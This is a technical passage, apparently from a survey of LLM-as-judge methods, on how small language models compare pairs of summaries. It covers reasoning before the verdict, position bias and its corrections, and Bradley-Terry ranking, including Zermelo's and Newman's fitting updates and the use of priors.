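The position of the question could also matter. A decoder-only model such as Qwen2.5 reads from left to right, so if the question comes last, the model processes both stories before seeing it. In *Mind the Gap*, putting the answer options before the question cut Llama 3.1's accuracy from 63.9 to 48.0 per cent. The effect is probably smaller for judging, because the question is short and the texts make sense without it, but it would be easy to test. Flan-T5's encoder processes the whole prompt at once, so the position of the question should matter less.

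### Reasoning before the verdict

Many evaluators ask the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, rather than answer immediately as in the setup so far. This is known as chain-of-thought prompting, and newer models often do it by default. The evaluator can still read the logits of the final verdict, but the resulting probability is now conditional on the reasoning the judge has just written.

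By the time the judge reaches its verdict, its own explanation is part of the text it is continuing. If it has just written that summary B repeats itself and misses the main event, "A" is almost certain to follow. The judge's overall probability for A is an average over all the explanations it might have written:

P(A) = sum over explanations of P(explanation) × P(A | explanation)

Suppose 69 per cent of the explanations a model might generate favour A, and the model gives the verdict its explanation favours with a probability of 0.98. The overall probability of A is 0.69 × 0.98 + 0.31 × 0.02, or about 0.68. But an evaluator who generates one explanation will see either 0.98 or 0.02. Estimating the 0.68 requires averaging over many explanations, which brings back the sampling error of the counting method and takes much more computation per sample.

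Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how much reasoning narrows the spread of a judge's probabilities. They put the possible verdicts on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the standard deviation of the judge's probability distribution over them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average standard deviation fell from 0.318 without reasoning to 0.215 with it on RewardBench, and from 0.331 to 0.186 on MT-Bench. With only two verdicts, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the RewardBench figures match a judge that always gives its preferred reply a probability of about 0.89 without reasoning and 0.95 with it. For GPT-4o, the average fell from 0.065 to 0.002, so with reasoning it put almost all the probability on a single verdict.

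The small judges' verdicts were nevertheless more accurate with reasoning. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge preferred the right reply, using probabilities averaged over both orders:

| Judge | RewardBench, reasoning | RewardBench, direct | MT-Bench, reasoning | MT-Bench, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2 | 68.6 | 80.0 | 76.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.9 | 59.1 | 73.5 | 65.5 |
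| Prometheus-2-7B | 69.7 | 48.8 | 75.4 | 33.4 |
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 90.5 | 87.3 | 85.9 |

Wang, Zhang and Choi argue that comparing two texts is hard for a small model, so the benefit of reasoning before answering often outweighs the loss of detail in the probabilities. This doesn't explain why Prometheus-2, a model trained specifically for evaluation, scored only 33.4 per cent on MT-Bench when it answered directly. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent, so the probabilities at that point in the reply probably didn't reflect the model's preferences.

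The benefit of reasoning also depends on the material. Most of Llama-3.1-8B's improvement on RewardBench came from mathematics and code, where its accuracy rose from 64.6 to 78.3 per cent. On ordinary chat replies it was slightly better without reasoning, at 93.0 against 90.5 per cent. On a harder set of chat replies, reasoning raised its accuracy only from 44.1 to 50.0 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Summaries and stories are more like chat than like mathematics, so the case for reasoning is weaker for them than for RewardBench as a whole.

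Later work mostly favours reasoning, with similar exceptions. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that models that reason before answering are more accurate and less biased than those that don't, and that better prompts don't close the gap. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found consistent gains from reasoning in models with 8 billion parameters and much smaller gains in models with around 30 billion. The gains were larger for problems with checkable answers than for open-ended writing.

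*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that Qwen3 judges did better when they reasoned, except at 1.7 billion parameters, where the model often skipped the reasoning even when it was switched on. Further training on preference examples greatly narrowed the gap between reasoning and direct judges. The study compared the judges' verdicts with those of a larger language model, not humans.

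Newer small models also need a little more care in setting up the prompt, because some reason before giving a verdict. When they do, the first token after the prompt begins that reasoning, and its logits for A and B mean very little. *SLMJury* (2026) switches off Qwen3's thinking mode and allows only 10 tokens for a direct verdict, and allows 8,192 tokens when thinking is on. Three of its other judges, from Microsoft's Phi-4 family, produce reasoning whatever the setting.

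The strongest argument against reasoning is that it is slow. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 with reasoning scored 84.0 per cent on JudgeBench, a test of hard judgements about correctness, matching GPT-5.6 without reasoning. But it took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop, against 0.70 seconds for Kev-4B, a model of the same size designed to decide directly. At those speeds, the 24,000 comparisons needed to rank SummEval's summaries on a single quality would take about a month with Qwen3.5 and under five hours with Kev-4B.

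## How the order of the two texts sways the verdict

A judge that responded only to quality would give the same verdict whichever text came first, and its two probabilities for a pair would add up to 1. If it gave text i a probability of 0.7 when i came first, it would give text j 0.3 when j came first. Small judges rarely behave like this. In the earlier example with three summaries, the sums p_ij + p_ji were 1.20, 1.20 and 1.30, which shows a bias toward whichever summary came first.

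A judge has position bias when p_ij + p_ji differs from 1 in the same direction across many pairs. If the sum averages above 1, the judge tends to pick the text shown first, and if it averages below 1, the text shown second.

### Bias, scatter and close calls

A single pair with a sum of 1.2 doesn't establish position bias. Swapping the texts changes the whole prompt, and the probabilities can shift for reasons peculiar to those two texts. If the next pair has a sum of 0.8, order affected both results, but the judge favored neither position on average. A single correction to the judge can remove a consistent preference for one position, but not a preference that changes direction from pair to pair.

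*Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (Liusie, Fathullah and Gales, 2024) measured the two effects separately. "Permutation sensitivity" is how far the probabilities move, on average, when the texts swap positions. "Positional bias" is how strongly the judge favours one position overall. When the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 compared SummEval summaries on coherence, both figures were 0.42, so it must have favoured the same position in nearly every pair. The 7-billion-parameter Llama2-chat had a sensitivity of 0.30 but a bias of only 0.09, so most of its order effects cancelled out across pairs.

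Sampling the judge's answers adds randomness. If an unbiased judge prefers text i with a probability of 0.69 in either order, and one answer is sampled in each order, the answers will differ 43 per cent of the time (2 × 0.69 × 0.31). Reading the probabilities from the logits avoids this randomness.

A weak preference isn't bias either. Probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 add up to 1, and may simply mean that the texts are about equally good. But close pairs are the ones where bias can decide the verdict. Let d be the judge's preference for text i over text j, and b its pull towards the first place, both measured as gaps between logits. Then

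p_ij = logistic(b + d) and p_ji = logistic(b − d)

If b is positive, whichever text comes first wins in both orders when d lies between −b and b. A judge with a constant pull therefore changes its verdict more often when the texts are similar, so its flip rate (the share of pairs where the verdict changes with the order) depends partly on the texts it compares.

### Counting verdicts for the first place

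The usual way to measure position bias is to run every pair in both orders and count the share of verdicts that favor the text shown first. Each text then appears first as often as second, so differences in quality cancel out and an unbiased judge scores 0.50. In the three-summary example, the text shown first won four of the six comparisons, a share of 0.67.

Showing each pair in only one order can be very misleading, since a good judge will often pick the first text if the better one usually comes first. The standard loader for RewardBench always puts the preferred reply first, so a judge that always chose the first reply would score 100 per cent. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had to randomise the order before using the benchmark.

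In their 2023 experiments, Liusie and colleagues counted first-place verdicts on SummEval for four judges. The first figure in each cell is for the shorter of their two prompt templates and the second for the longer:

| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 0.37 / 0.43 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.41 / 0.44 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 0.18 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.17 | 0.23 / 0.26 |
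| Llama2-chat, 7 billion | 0.41 / 0.68 | 0.17 / 0.56 | 0.26 / 0.48 | 0.18 / 0.45 |
| Llama2-chat, 13 billion | 0.31 / 0.29 | 0.37 / 0.30 | 0.18 / 0.19 | 0.32 / 0.26 |

(The paper's main table labels the 11-billion Flan-T5 "7B", but the appendix gives the right size.)

Thirty of the 32 figures are below 0.50, so these judges mostly favoured the text shown second. The paper's text mentions judges choosing the first option 80 per cent of the time, which doesn't match its own SummEval figures. The larger Flan-T5 had the strongest bias, choosing the second summary in 87 per cent of its fluency comparisons. The smaller Flan-T5 chose between the two positions much more evenly, and Liusie and colleagues suggest this difference may be why the larger model ranked summaries no better than the smaller one.

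The same judge can favour different positions on different datasets. The 13-billion-parameter Llama2-chat favoured the text shown second on SummEval but the one shown first on TopicalChat, where it chose the first reply 62 to 74 per cent of the time.

The most extreme figures come from WebNLG, a collection of short texts that systems generated from structured facts. When judging which text had the right meaning, the 7-billion-parameter Llama2-chat chose the first text in 98 per cent of comparisons with one template and 90 per cent with the other. Its accuracy was 48.3 per cent, no better than guessing. The 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 chose the first text 89 and 85 per cent of the time, with an accuracy of 51.8 per cent. Both models seem to have been almost unable to tell which text was right, and so to have chosen by position.

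The larger Flan-T5 strongly favored one position when comparing summaries, even though it could judge them reasonably well, so inability can't be the whole explanation for the bias. Order affected the same model much less on RACE++, a set of multiple-choice reading questions, where its permutation sensitivity was 0.10. Liusie, Fathullah and Gales think that training on exam questions probably taught the model to ignore the order of the options there, but that this didn't extend to comparing summaries.

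### Audits of newer judges

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for Qwen2.5. KC tested a compressed version of the 7-billion-parameter model in four languages. For each language, KC took ten good answers and damaged each in five ways, such as cutting off the end, shuffling the sentences or changing the numbers, at two levels of severity. This gave 100 pairs per language in which the undamaged answer should win. The model judged every pair in both orders.

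KC reports position bias as the undamaged answer's win rate when it came first minus its win rate when it came second. If the judge declared no ties, the share of verdicts for the first place is 0.50 plus half that difference:

| Language | Accuracy (%) | First-place share | Same verdict in both orders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5 | 0.535 | 63 |
| Hindi | 83.5 | 0.545 | 67 |
| Arabic | 77.0 | 0.480 | 64 |
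| Swahili | 66.0 | 0.460 | 48 |

With so few answers, none of these shares is clearly different from 0.50. Yet swapping the order changed between 33 and 52 per cent of the verdicts. In Swahili, again assuming no ties, the judge chose whichever text came first in both orders for 22 pairs, and whichever came second for 30. These two groups nearly cancelled out, so most of the effect of order would not be visible from the first-place share alone.

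The English and Hindi figures also imply that the judge never preferred the damaged answer in both orders, so an evaluator who kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped would have made no errors in those two languages. This is unlikely to hold on SummEval, because deliberately damaged text is probably easier to spot than the weaker of two ordinary summaries.

Norman and colleagues audited 21 judges, most of them much larger. They measured position bias on MT-Bench as the distance from 0.50 of the share of verdicts favoring the text shown first. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3 at 8 billion parameters, the smallest judge in the study.

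The figure of 0.192 needs caution because it is hard to reconcile with the flip rate of 0.189 that Norman and colleagues report for Qwen3 on MT-Bench. If the judge has only two possible verdicts, a pair moves the first-place share away from 0.50 only when its verdict flips, so the bias can be at most half the flip rate, or about 0.095. Ties might explain the discrepancy, because each tie lowers the share of first-place wins even if the judge has no bias. Alternatively, the calculation may differ from the stated formula. Norman and colleagues also don't say which place Qwen3 favoured.

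The flip rates are easier to interpret. Qwen3 changed its verdict when the two texts were swapped on 18.9 per cent of MT-Bench pairs and 36.7 per cent of JudgeBench pairs. Random variation between runs doesn't explain these changes. Qwen3's test-retest reliability, which measures agreement between repeated runs on the same prompts, was 0.992 out of 1 on MT-Bench, the highest in the study. Norman and colleagues use this case to warn that a judge can be almost perfectly repeatable and still depend heavily on position.

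Most judges flipped more often on JudgeBench, where the average rate was 17.3 per cent, than on MT-Bench, where it was 9.9 per cent. The rate for Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, rose from 7.7 per cent on MT-Bench to 25.3 per cent on JudgeBench. The formula with b and d predicts this increase if judges have weaker preferences on harder questions. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the most accurate judges on JudgeBench, flipped less there than on MT-Bench (2.2 against 3.8 per cent).

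Other recent measurements vary just as widely. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 76.2 per cent of 1,120 answer pairs for Llama 3 at 8 billion parameters, 44.4 per cent for Qwen3 at 4 billion and 25.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A judge choosing at random would be inconsistent half the time, so the Llama figure points to a strong effect of position. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first reply won on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge and on 17 of 29 with GPT-4.1-mini. The sample is tiny, and the second result is well within what chance would produce.

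### Averaging the two orders

The most direct correction is the two-order average. If p_ij is 0.69 and p_ji is 0.55, the average for text i is

(0.69 + 1 − 0.55)/2 = 0.57

The judge prefers text i slightly, although it chose whichever text came first.

Under the simple model with b and d, the average always points to the text the judge would prefer without the pull, but it understates strong preferences. If b and d are both 2, the two orders give text i probabilities of 0.98 and 0.50, which average to 0.74, whereas a judge with the same preference and no pull would give 0.88. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this distortion by estimating the pull as a parameter inside the ranking model.

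With every pair compared in both orders, averaging the raw probabilities corrects for order. Each text's score includes its probabilities from both positions, so averaging the two orders of each pair first gives the same scores. The same is true of a soft Bradley-Terry model, because its fit depends only on the sum of the two probabilities for each text. A separate correction matters when the evaluator uses hard verdicts or only some of the comparisons.

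### Why hard verdicts still lose information

Hard verdicts record only the winner of each comparison. If the judge gives text i a probability of 0.69 when i comes first, and text j a probability of 0.55 when j comes first, each text wins once. The pair ends in a draw, even though the judge prefers text i with an average probability of 0.57.

Judging each pair in both orders makes the count fair, because every text gets the same help from position, but it can't recover distinctions that are missing from the verdicts. If a judge always picks the text shown first, each of the N texts wins its N − 1 comparisons when shown first and loses its N − 1 comparisons when shown second, so they all tie with a win rate of 0.50. A judge with a weaker position bias can still separate texts that are far apart, but it records draws between close ones.

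The order of the two steps therefore matters. Qian and colleagues average the probabilities before turning them into wins and losses, so a pair with probabilities of 0.69 and 0.55 counts as a win for text i.

### Moving the threshold

A correction that needs less computation changes the probability threshold above which the first text wins, which is normally 0.50. Liusie and colleagues choose the threshold so that the first and second texts each win half the time. For a complete set of comparisons, this threshold is the median of all the probabilities.

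If the threshold is 0.62, text i wins when it comes first, because 0.69 is above the threshold. It also wins when text j comes first, because 0.55 is below it. The draw becomes two wins for text i. Equivalently, the evaluator can multiply the odds for the first place by a constant α:

corrected p_ij = α × p_ij / (α × p_ij + 1 − p_ij)

The corrected probability exceeds 0.50 exactly when the original exceeds 1/(1 + α), so a threshold of 0.62 on the original probability corresponds to an α of about 0.61. This correction subtracts a constant of about 0.5 from the gap between the logits of A and B.

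Setting the threshold takes no human marks, only a sample of comparisons in which neither position tends to hold the better text. After that, one call per pair is enough, which cuts the calls for a SummEval article from 240 to 120. The threshold needs to be set again for each judge, quality and prompt template, because the pull toward one position can change a lot between them, as the table of SummEval shares shows. The method also requires the judge's probabilities, so it doesn't help when a service returns only a written verdict.

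Liusie and colleagues tested the correction on complete sets of comparisons, ranking texts by win count. It raised the Spearman correlation of the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 from 44.7 to 48.5, averaged over ten qualities from SummEval, TopicalChat and WebNLG. The 3-billion version, which had little bias to remove, rose only from 44.2 to 44.4. The gains for Llama2-chat were also small, from 29.6 to 30.2 at 7 billion parameters and from 41.2 to 42.4 at 13 billion.

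Most of the larger Flan-T5's improvement came from dialogue. Its correlation for continuity on TopicalChat rose from 42.2 to 59.5, which accounts for nearly half of the average gain. On SummEval it gained only 2.5 points for consistency, 1.3 for relevance and 0.5 for fluency, even though it very strongly favoured the second summary there. The complete sets of comparisons had already balanced the advantage each summary got from its position, so there was less bias left to correct.

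For individual verdicts the benefit is larger. Liusie, Fathullah and Gales compared the threshold with the two-order average by counting how often each picked the summary that human raters found more coherent:

| Judge | No correction (%) | Threshold (%) | Two-order average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 69.2 | 70.5 | 71.7 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.6 | 67.3 | 68.9 |
| Llama2-chat, 7 billion | 62.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 |
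| Llama2-chat, 13 billion | 62.3 | 65.8 | 68.6 |

The threshold corrected most of the order effect for the larger Flan-T5, which nearly always favoured the same position. It didn't help the 7-billion-parameter Llama2-chat, whose biases towards the first and second positions mostly cancelled out. Averaging over both orders worked better for all four judges but doubled the number of calls. It seems worthwhile unless calls are limited.

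Neither correction improves the judge's underlying preferences. In the three-summary example, summary 2 wins both of its comparisons with summary 3 at a threshold of 0.65, but the human raters preferred summary 3.

### Training a judge to ignore order

Liusie, Fathullah and Gales also tried to get the benefit of both orders from a single call. They used the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 as a teacher and averaged its judgments over both orders for summaries of 70 SummEval articles. They then trained smaller models, of 110 million and 330 million parameters, to predict those averages from either order. The training used no human marks, and about 2,000 examples were enough for coherence.

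Order had little effect on the trained models. The best of them on coherence, a 330-million-parameter version of DeBERTa (a model built to classify text rather than write it), had a permutation sensitivity of 0.04, compared with the teacher's 0.42. Its accuracy on 20 other articles was 65.1 per cent, while the teacher's was 61.6 per cent with one order and 68.9 with both. On fluency, it reached 64.9 per cent, higher than the teacher even with both orders (61.4). On consistency, it reached 71.5 per cent, slightly above the teacher's 70.5 with one order and well below the teacher's 79.7 with both.

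In a second version, the small model also received one verdict sampled from the biased teacher and learned to correct it. This raised the best accuracy on coherence to 66.7 per cent, but it still requires running the large teacher model once per pair.

These results may not carry over to new material. The test articles weren't used in training, but the same 16 systems wrote the summaries for both training and testing, so a small model could have gained accuracy by learning to recognise the better systems' style. Liusie, Fathullah and Gales didn't test the trained models on other kinds of text.

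## Turning verdicts into scores with win counts, averages and the Bradley-Terry model

After the comparisons, an evaluator has a number for every pair of texts but still no ranking. Of the four common methods for producing one, two add up each text's results and two fit a statistical model. When the judge has compared every pair, the model puts the texts in exactly the same order as the totals do.

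### Win ratio and average probability

A text's win ratio is the share of its comparisons that it wins, where a win means the judge gives it a probability above 0.5. Its average probability is the mean of the probabilities the judge gives it over all its comparisons. When text i comes second in the prompt, after text j, its probability is 1 − p_ji, where p_ji is the probability the judge gives text j.

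In the earlier example with three summaries, the two-order averages were 0.70 (summary 1 against 2), 0.80 (1 against 3) and 0.60 (2 against 3), which gave average probabilities of 0.75, 0.45 and 0.30. Summary 1 wins both comparisons, summary 2 wins one and summary 3 wins none, so the win ratios are 1, 0.5 and 0. Both methods give the same ranking, but only the average probabilities show that summary 2 is closer to summary 3 than to summary 1.

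Neither method accounts for how good the opponents were. A win over the best summary counts the same as a win over the worst. This is fair when the judge has compared every pair of texts, but it can be unfair when the judge has compared only some of them.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model takes opponents into account, because it bases each win probability on the latent scores of both texts:

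P(i beats j) = logistic(s_i − s_j)

Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician, published the model in 1929 to rate chess players from tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, apparently unaware of his work, proposed it again in 1952, and it took their names. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists later uses that include wine tasting, journal citations and the choice of fonts. Chess's Elo ratings come from a closely related method.

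Thurstone's law uses the normal curve, while the Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic curve. The two curves have nearly the same shape, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted models are usually very similar.

Under the logistic curve, odds multiply. If text A has odds of 2 to 1 against B, and B has odds of 3 to 1 against C, then A must have odds of 6 to 1 against C, a probability of 0.86. A judge's probabilities rarely follow this rule exactly. In the example, summary 1 has odds of 2.33 to 1 against summary 2, which has odds of 1.5 to 1 against summary 3. Multiplying these gives odds of 3.5 to 1 for summary 1 against summary 3, or a probability of 0.78, but the judge gave 0.80. No set of scores can match all three probabilities, so the evaluator has to look for the scores that fit them best.

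The usual choice is the set of scores with the highest likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the results that actually occurred. For hard Bradley-Terry, each result is a verdict, y_ij, which is 1 if the judge prefers text i and 0 if it prefers text j. The likelihood is a product over all the comparisons:

L_hard = product of logistic(s_i − s_j)^(y_ij) × (1 − logistic(s_i − s_j))^(1 − y_ij)

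The exponents leave one factor for each comparison. If text i won, the second factor is raised to the power of 0 and becomes 1, leaving only the probability that i wins. If text j won, the first factor becomes 1, leaving only the probability that j wins.

Soft Bradley-Terry replaces the verdict with the preference probability:

L_soft = product of logistic(s_i − s_j)^(p_ij) × (1 − logistic(s_i − s_j))^(1 − p_ij)

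A probability of 0.70 therefore counts as 0.70 of a win for text i and 0.30 of a win for text j. If the evaluator sampled the judge's answer to the same prompt thousands of times, about 70 per cent of the answers would favour text i, and fitting hard Bradley-Terry to all of them would give the same best scores as the soft version. Fractional wins aren't observed results, however, so strictly speaking the soft version doesn't calculate the probability of anything that happened.

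### Finding the best scores

It is easier to work with the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns the product into a sum and has its maximum at the same scores. For one comparison, the soft version contributes

p_ij × ln(logistic(s_i − s_j)) + (1 − p_ij) × ln(1 − logistic(s_i − s_j))

The derivative of ln(logistic(x)) is 1 − logistic(x), and the derivative of ln(1 − logistic(x)) is −logistic(x). Differentiating the contribution with respect to s_i therefore gives

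p_ij × (1 − logistic(s_i − s_j)) − (1 − p_ij) × logistic(s_i − s_j) = p_ij − logistic(s_i − s_j)

This is the judge's probability minus the model's. At the maximum, these differences must add up to zero for each text:

sum of the judge's probabilities for text i = sum of the model's probabilities for text i

With hard verdicts, the left side is the number of comparisons the text won. Butler and Whelan (2000) state the condition for sports teams in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, where each team's observed number of wins must equal its expected number.

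For the three summaries, the best scores are about 0.74, −0.15 and −0.59, set to add up to zero. They reproduce each summary's total, although they don't exactly reproduce any of the judge's three probabilities:

| Pair | Difference in scores | Judge's probability | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.709 |
| 1 against 3 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 0.791 |
| 2 against 3 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.609 |

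Each summary has the same total from the judge as from the model. Summary 1's total is 1.50 (0.70 + 0.80 from the judge and 0.709 + 0.791 from the model), summary 2's is 0.90 (0.30 + 0.60 and 0.291 + 0.609), and summary 3's is 0.60 (0.20 + 0.40 and 0.209 + 0.391).

No formula gives these scores directly, so a program has to approach them in steps. Zermelo's method uses strengths, π_i = e^(s_i), which turn the model's probability into π_i/(π_i + π_j). Rearranging the condition on the totals gives an update for each strength:

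new π_i = W_i / sum over j of [n_ij / (π_i + π_j)]

Here W_i is text i's total and n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j. The program starts with any positive values for the strengths and repeats the update until the strengths stop changing.

Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the same condition differently. Let w_ij be the wins, or the total probability, that text i got against text j. Then

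new π_i = sum over j of [w_ij × π_j / (π_i + π_j)] / sum over j of [w_ji / (π_i + π_j)]

If all three summaries start with a strength of 1, Zermelo's update for summary 1 gives 1.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. Newman's gives (0.35 + 0.40)/(0.15 + 0.10) = 3. The program then updates summaries 2 and 3 in turn, using the latest strengths each time, and rescales so that the scores add up to zero. The scores after each full pass are

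| Pass | Zermelo | Newman |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41, 0.00, −0.41 | 0.67, −0.09, −0.59 |
| 2 | 0.58, −0.05, −0.53 | 0.75, −0.16, −0.59 |
| 3 | 0.66, −0.09, −0.57 | 0.74, −0.15, −0.59 |

Newman's update reaches the answer to two decimal places after three passes, while Zermelo's is still some distance from it. The difference can be much greater with more items. In Newman's simulations with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's method took about 1,270 passes on average and Newman's took 12. On five real datasets, Newman's method needed between 3.4 and 41 times fewer passes. The largest speed-up was on a dataset of 247,531 human judgements about which of two people in photographs looked older.

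*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) shows that Newman's version can fail to converge if the program updates all the strengths at once instead of one at a time. This mistake is easy to make because updating a whole array at once is often the natural way to write numerical code. Zermelo's slower method converges either way.

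Either method is fast enough to rank 16 summaries once, and the calls to the judge take far more time. In their 2024 experiments, Liusie and colleagues needed about an hour on one graphics card to collect the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5's comparisons for one SummEval quality. Speed matters more when an experiment refits the model many times. For each subset size they tried, Liusie and colleagues drew 100 random subsets of the comparisons for each article, which means 40,000 fits per judge over 100 articles and four qualities.

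### Texts that never lose

Hard Bradley-Terry has no best set of scores when a text wins all of its comparisons. When the two-order averages for the three summaries are turned into verdicts, summary 1 beats summaries 2 and 3, and summary 2 beats summary 3. With scores of 1, 0 and −1, the likelihood of those verdicts is 0.47. With scores of 2, 0 and −2 it is 0.76, and with 4, 0 and −4 it is 0.96. Spreading the scores further always increases the likelihood, so the best-fitting gap between summary 1 and the others is infinite.

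Removing the unbeaten text doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Here, summary 2 is unbeaten once summary 1 is gone. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that the best scores are finite only if a chain of wins leads from every text to every other.

Without some adjustment, hard Bradley-Terry can produce finite scores only if the language model judge contradicts itself. Suppose a judge's verdicts put 16 summaries in order, with one verdict per pair and no contradictions. The top summary beats all the others, the second beats every summary below it, and so on, so the gap between each summary's score and the next is infinite.

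Software may not make it obvious that some scores have no finite value. Butler and Whelan say this is the usual reason a fitting program reaches its iteration limit. The problem shows up sooner with Newman's update, because an unbeaten text immediately makes the denominator zero.

The standard remedy is to add a prior, an assumption about the scores, to the evidence. Under Newman's prior, a text's probability of beating an average text is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 before any comparisons are made. This is mathematically the same as giving every text two imaginary comparisons with an average text, one won and one lost. Every text then has at least one win and one loss, so the best-fitting scores are always finite. With this prior, the three verdicts give scores of 0.91, 0 and −0.91. The summaries are evenly spaced because the verdicts contain no information about how close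 any pair was.

Liusie and colleagues instead added 1/(N − 1) of a win to each comparison, which is one fifteenth of a win for the 16 summaries of a SummEval article. The choice of prior affects how spread out the scores are, so hard Bradley-Terry scores from papers with different priors aren't directly comparable.

Butler and Whelan describe a way to avoid priors. They sort the items into groups, where two items share a group only if a chain of wins leads from each to the other. They fit finite scores within each group, and where a chain of wins connects two groups in only one direction, they treat a win in that direction as certain. The scores then use only the observed comparisons, but a perfectly consistent judge would leave every text in its own group, so the method would rank the texts without showing how far apart they are.

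Soft Bradley-Terry rarely has this problem. A probability of 0.98 gives the weaker text 0.02 of a win, which is enough to keep the scores finite as long as the comparisons connect all the texts. The scores can still become infinite if rounding turns a probability close to 1 into exactly 1.

### Why the model and the totals agree on a complete set

With a complete set of comparisons, soft Bradley-Terry always ranks the texts in the same order as their average probabilities. This follows from the condition on the totals alone.

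Let a_i be text i's average probability after averaging the two orders. The text has N − 1 opponents, so its total is (N − 1) × a_i, and at the best scores

(N − 1) × a_i = sum over every other text j of logistic(s_i − s_j)

The sums for two different texts aren't quite alike, because each leaves out the text itself. Adding the missing term fixes this. The difference between a text's score and itself is zero, and logistic(0) is 0.5, so

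(N − 1) × a_i + 0.5 = sum over all N texts j of logistic(s_i − s_j)

Let F(x) be the sum of logistic(x − s_j) over all N texts. The right side is F(s_i), and F is the same function for every text. F increases with x because each of its terms does. If text i has a higher average probability than text k, then F(s_i) is greater than F(s_k), so s_i is greater than s_k. If the averages are equal, so are the scores.

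In the example, the left sides are 2.0, 1.4 and 1.1, and the scores that solve the equations are 0.74, −0.15 and −0.59.

Hard Bradley-Terry also ranks texts in the same order as their win ratios, provided the best scores are finite. The proof is the same, with the number of wins in place of the total probability. The usual priors don't change the order. Newman's prior adds one win to every text's total and 2 × logistic(s_i) to the other side of the equation, so that side still increases with s_i. If the prior used by Liusie and colleagues gives both texts in a pair the same extra fraction of a win, it adds the same amount to every total.

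If the judge has compared every pair in both orders, adding a constant bias towards the text shown first can change the scores and predicted probabilities, but it also leaves the ranking unchanged. Butler and Whelan describe a sporting version in which every team has the same home advantage. If b is the bias in logits, text i's expected total against text j over the two orders is logistic(s_i − s_j + b) + logistic(s_i − s_j − b), which still increases with s_i.

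The result depends on the logistic curve. In a model based on Thurstone's normal curve, the best scores depend on more than the win totals, so the ranking could differ slightly. Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1963 derivation of the Bradley-Terry model by Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber. It starts from the requirement that a text's number of wins contain all the information about its strength.

Because of that requirement, hard Bradley-Terry on a complete set of comparisons can only spread the disagreement among a judge's contradictory verdicts, without identifying which are wrong. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Reversing all three verdicts leaves each text with the same number of wins, so the scores don't change.

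The 2024 results of Liusie and colleagues bear this out. These are the Spearman correlations with human scores on SummEval, averaged over the four qualities, with all 240 comparisons for each article:

| Judge | Win ratio | Hard Bradley-Terry | Average probability | Soft Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat, 7 billion | 27.8 | 27.9 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Llama2-chat, 13 billion | 39.3 | 39.3 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
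| Mistral, 7 billion | 38.1 | 38.1 | 37.7 | 37.7 |
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 43.6 | 43.6 | 44.3 | 44.3 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

Average probability and soft Bradley-Terry give matching results for all five judges on both SummEval and TopicalChat. The hard methods differ by 0.1 for one judge on SummEval and by up to 0.5 on TopicalChat, where the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scores 45.3 with the win ratio and 44.8 with hard Bradley-Terry. Ties probably cause these differences. With only six replies to rank, many have the same number of wins, so the win ratio gives them equal scores. A program that fits the Bradley-Terry model can stop slightly short of the best scores and separate these replies by a tiny amount, in an arbitrary order. Probabilities almost never tie, so the soft methods don't have this problem.

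Using probabilities instead of verdicts makes little difference here, at most 0.7 points. It matters more when the judge makes fewer comparisons.

Liusie and colleagues write that soft Bradley-Terry "will lead to a different solution" from averaging on a complete set of comparisons. The scores do differ, but the ranking is the same. Average probabilities all lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far apart the scores of the best and worst texts can be, while Bradley-Terry scores can spread out further. This spacing affects the Pearson correlation with human scores. For the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 on SummEval, the correlation is 49.4 with average probabilities and 50.0 with soft Bradley-Terry. Mistral improves the most, from 39.9 to 41.3. On TopicalChat, though, the smaller Llama2-chat falls from 31.5 to 30.7, so Bradley-Terry spacing isn't always closer to the spacing of human scores.

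### A nine-point gap that the model can't explain

Qian and colleagues report something that looks incompatible with this proof. They also made every comparison on SummEval, but found that Bradley-Terry usually ranked the summaries much better than averaging did. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the Spearman correlations were

| Quality | Average probability | Hard Bradley-Terry | Soft Bradley-Terry |
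|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 43.9 | 46.9 | 48.4 |
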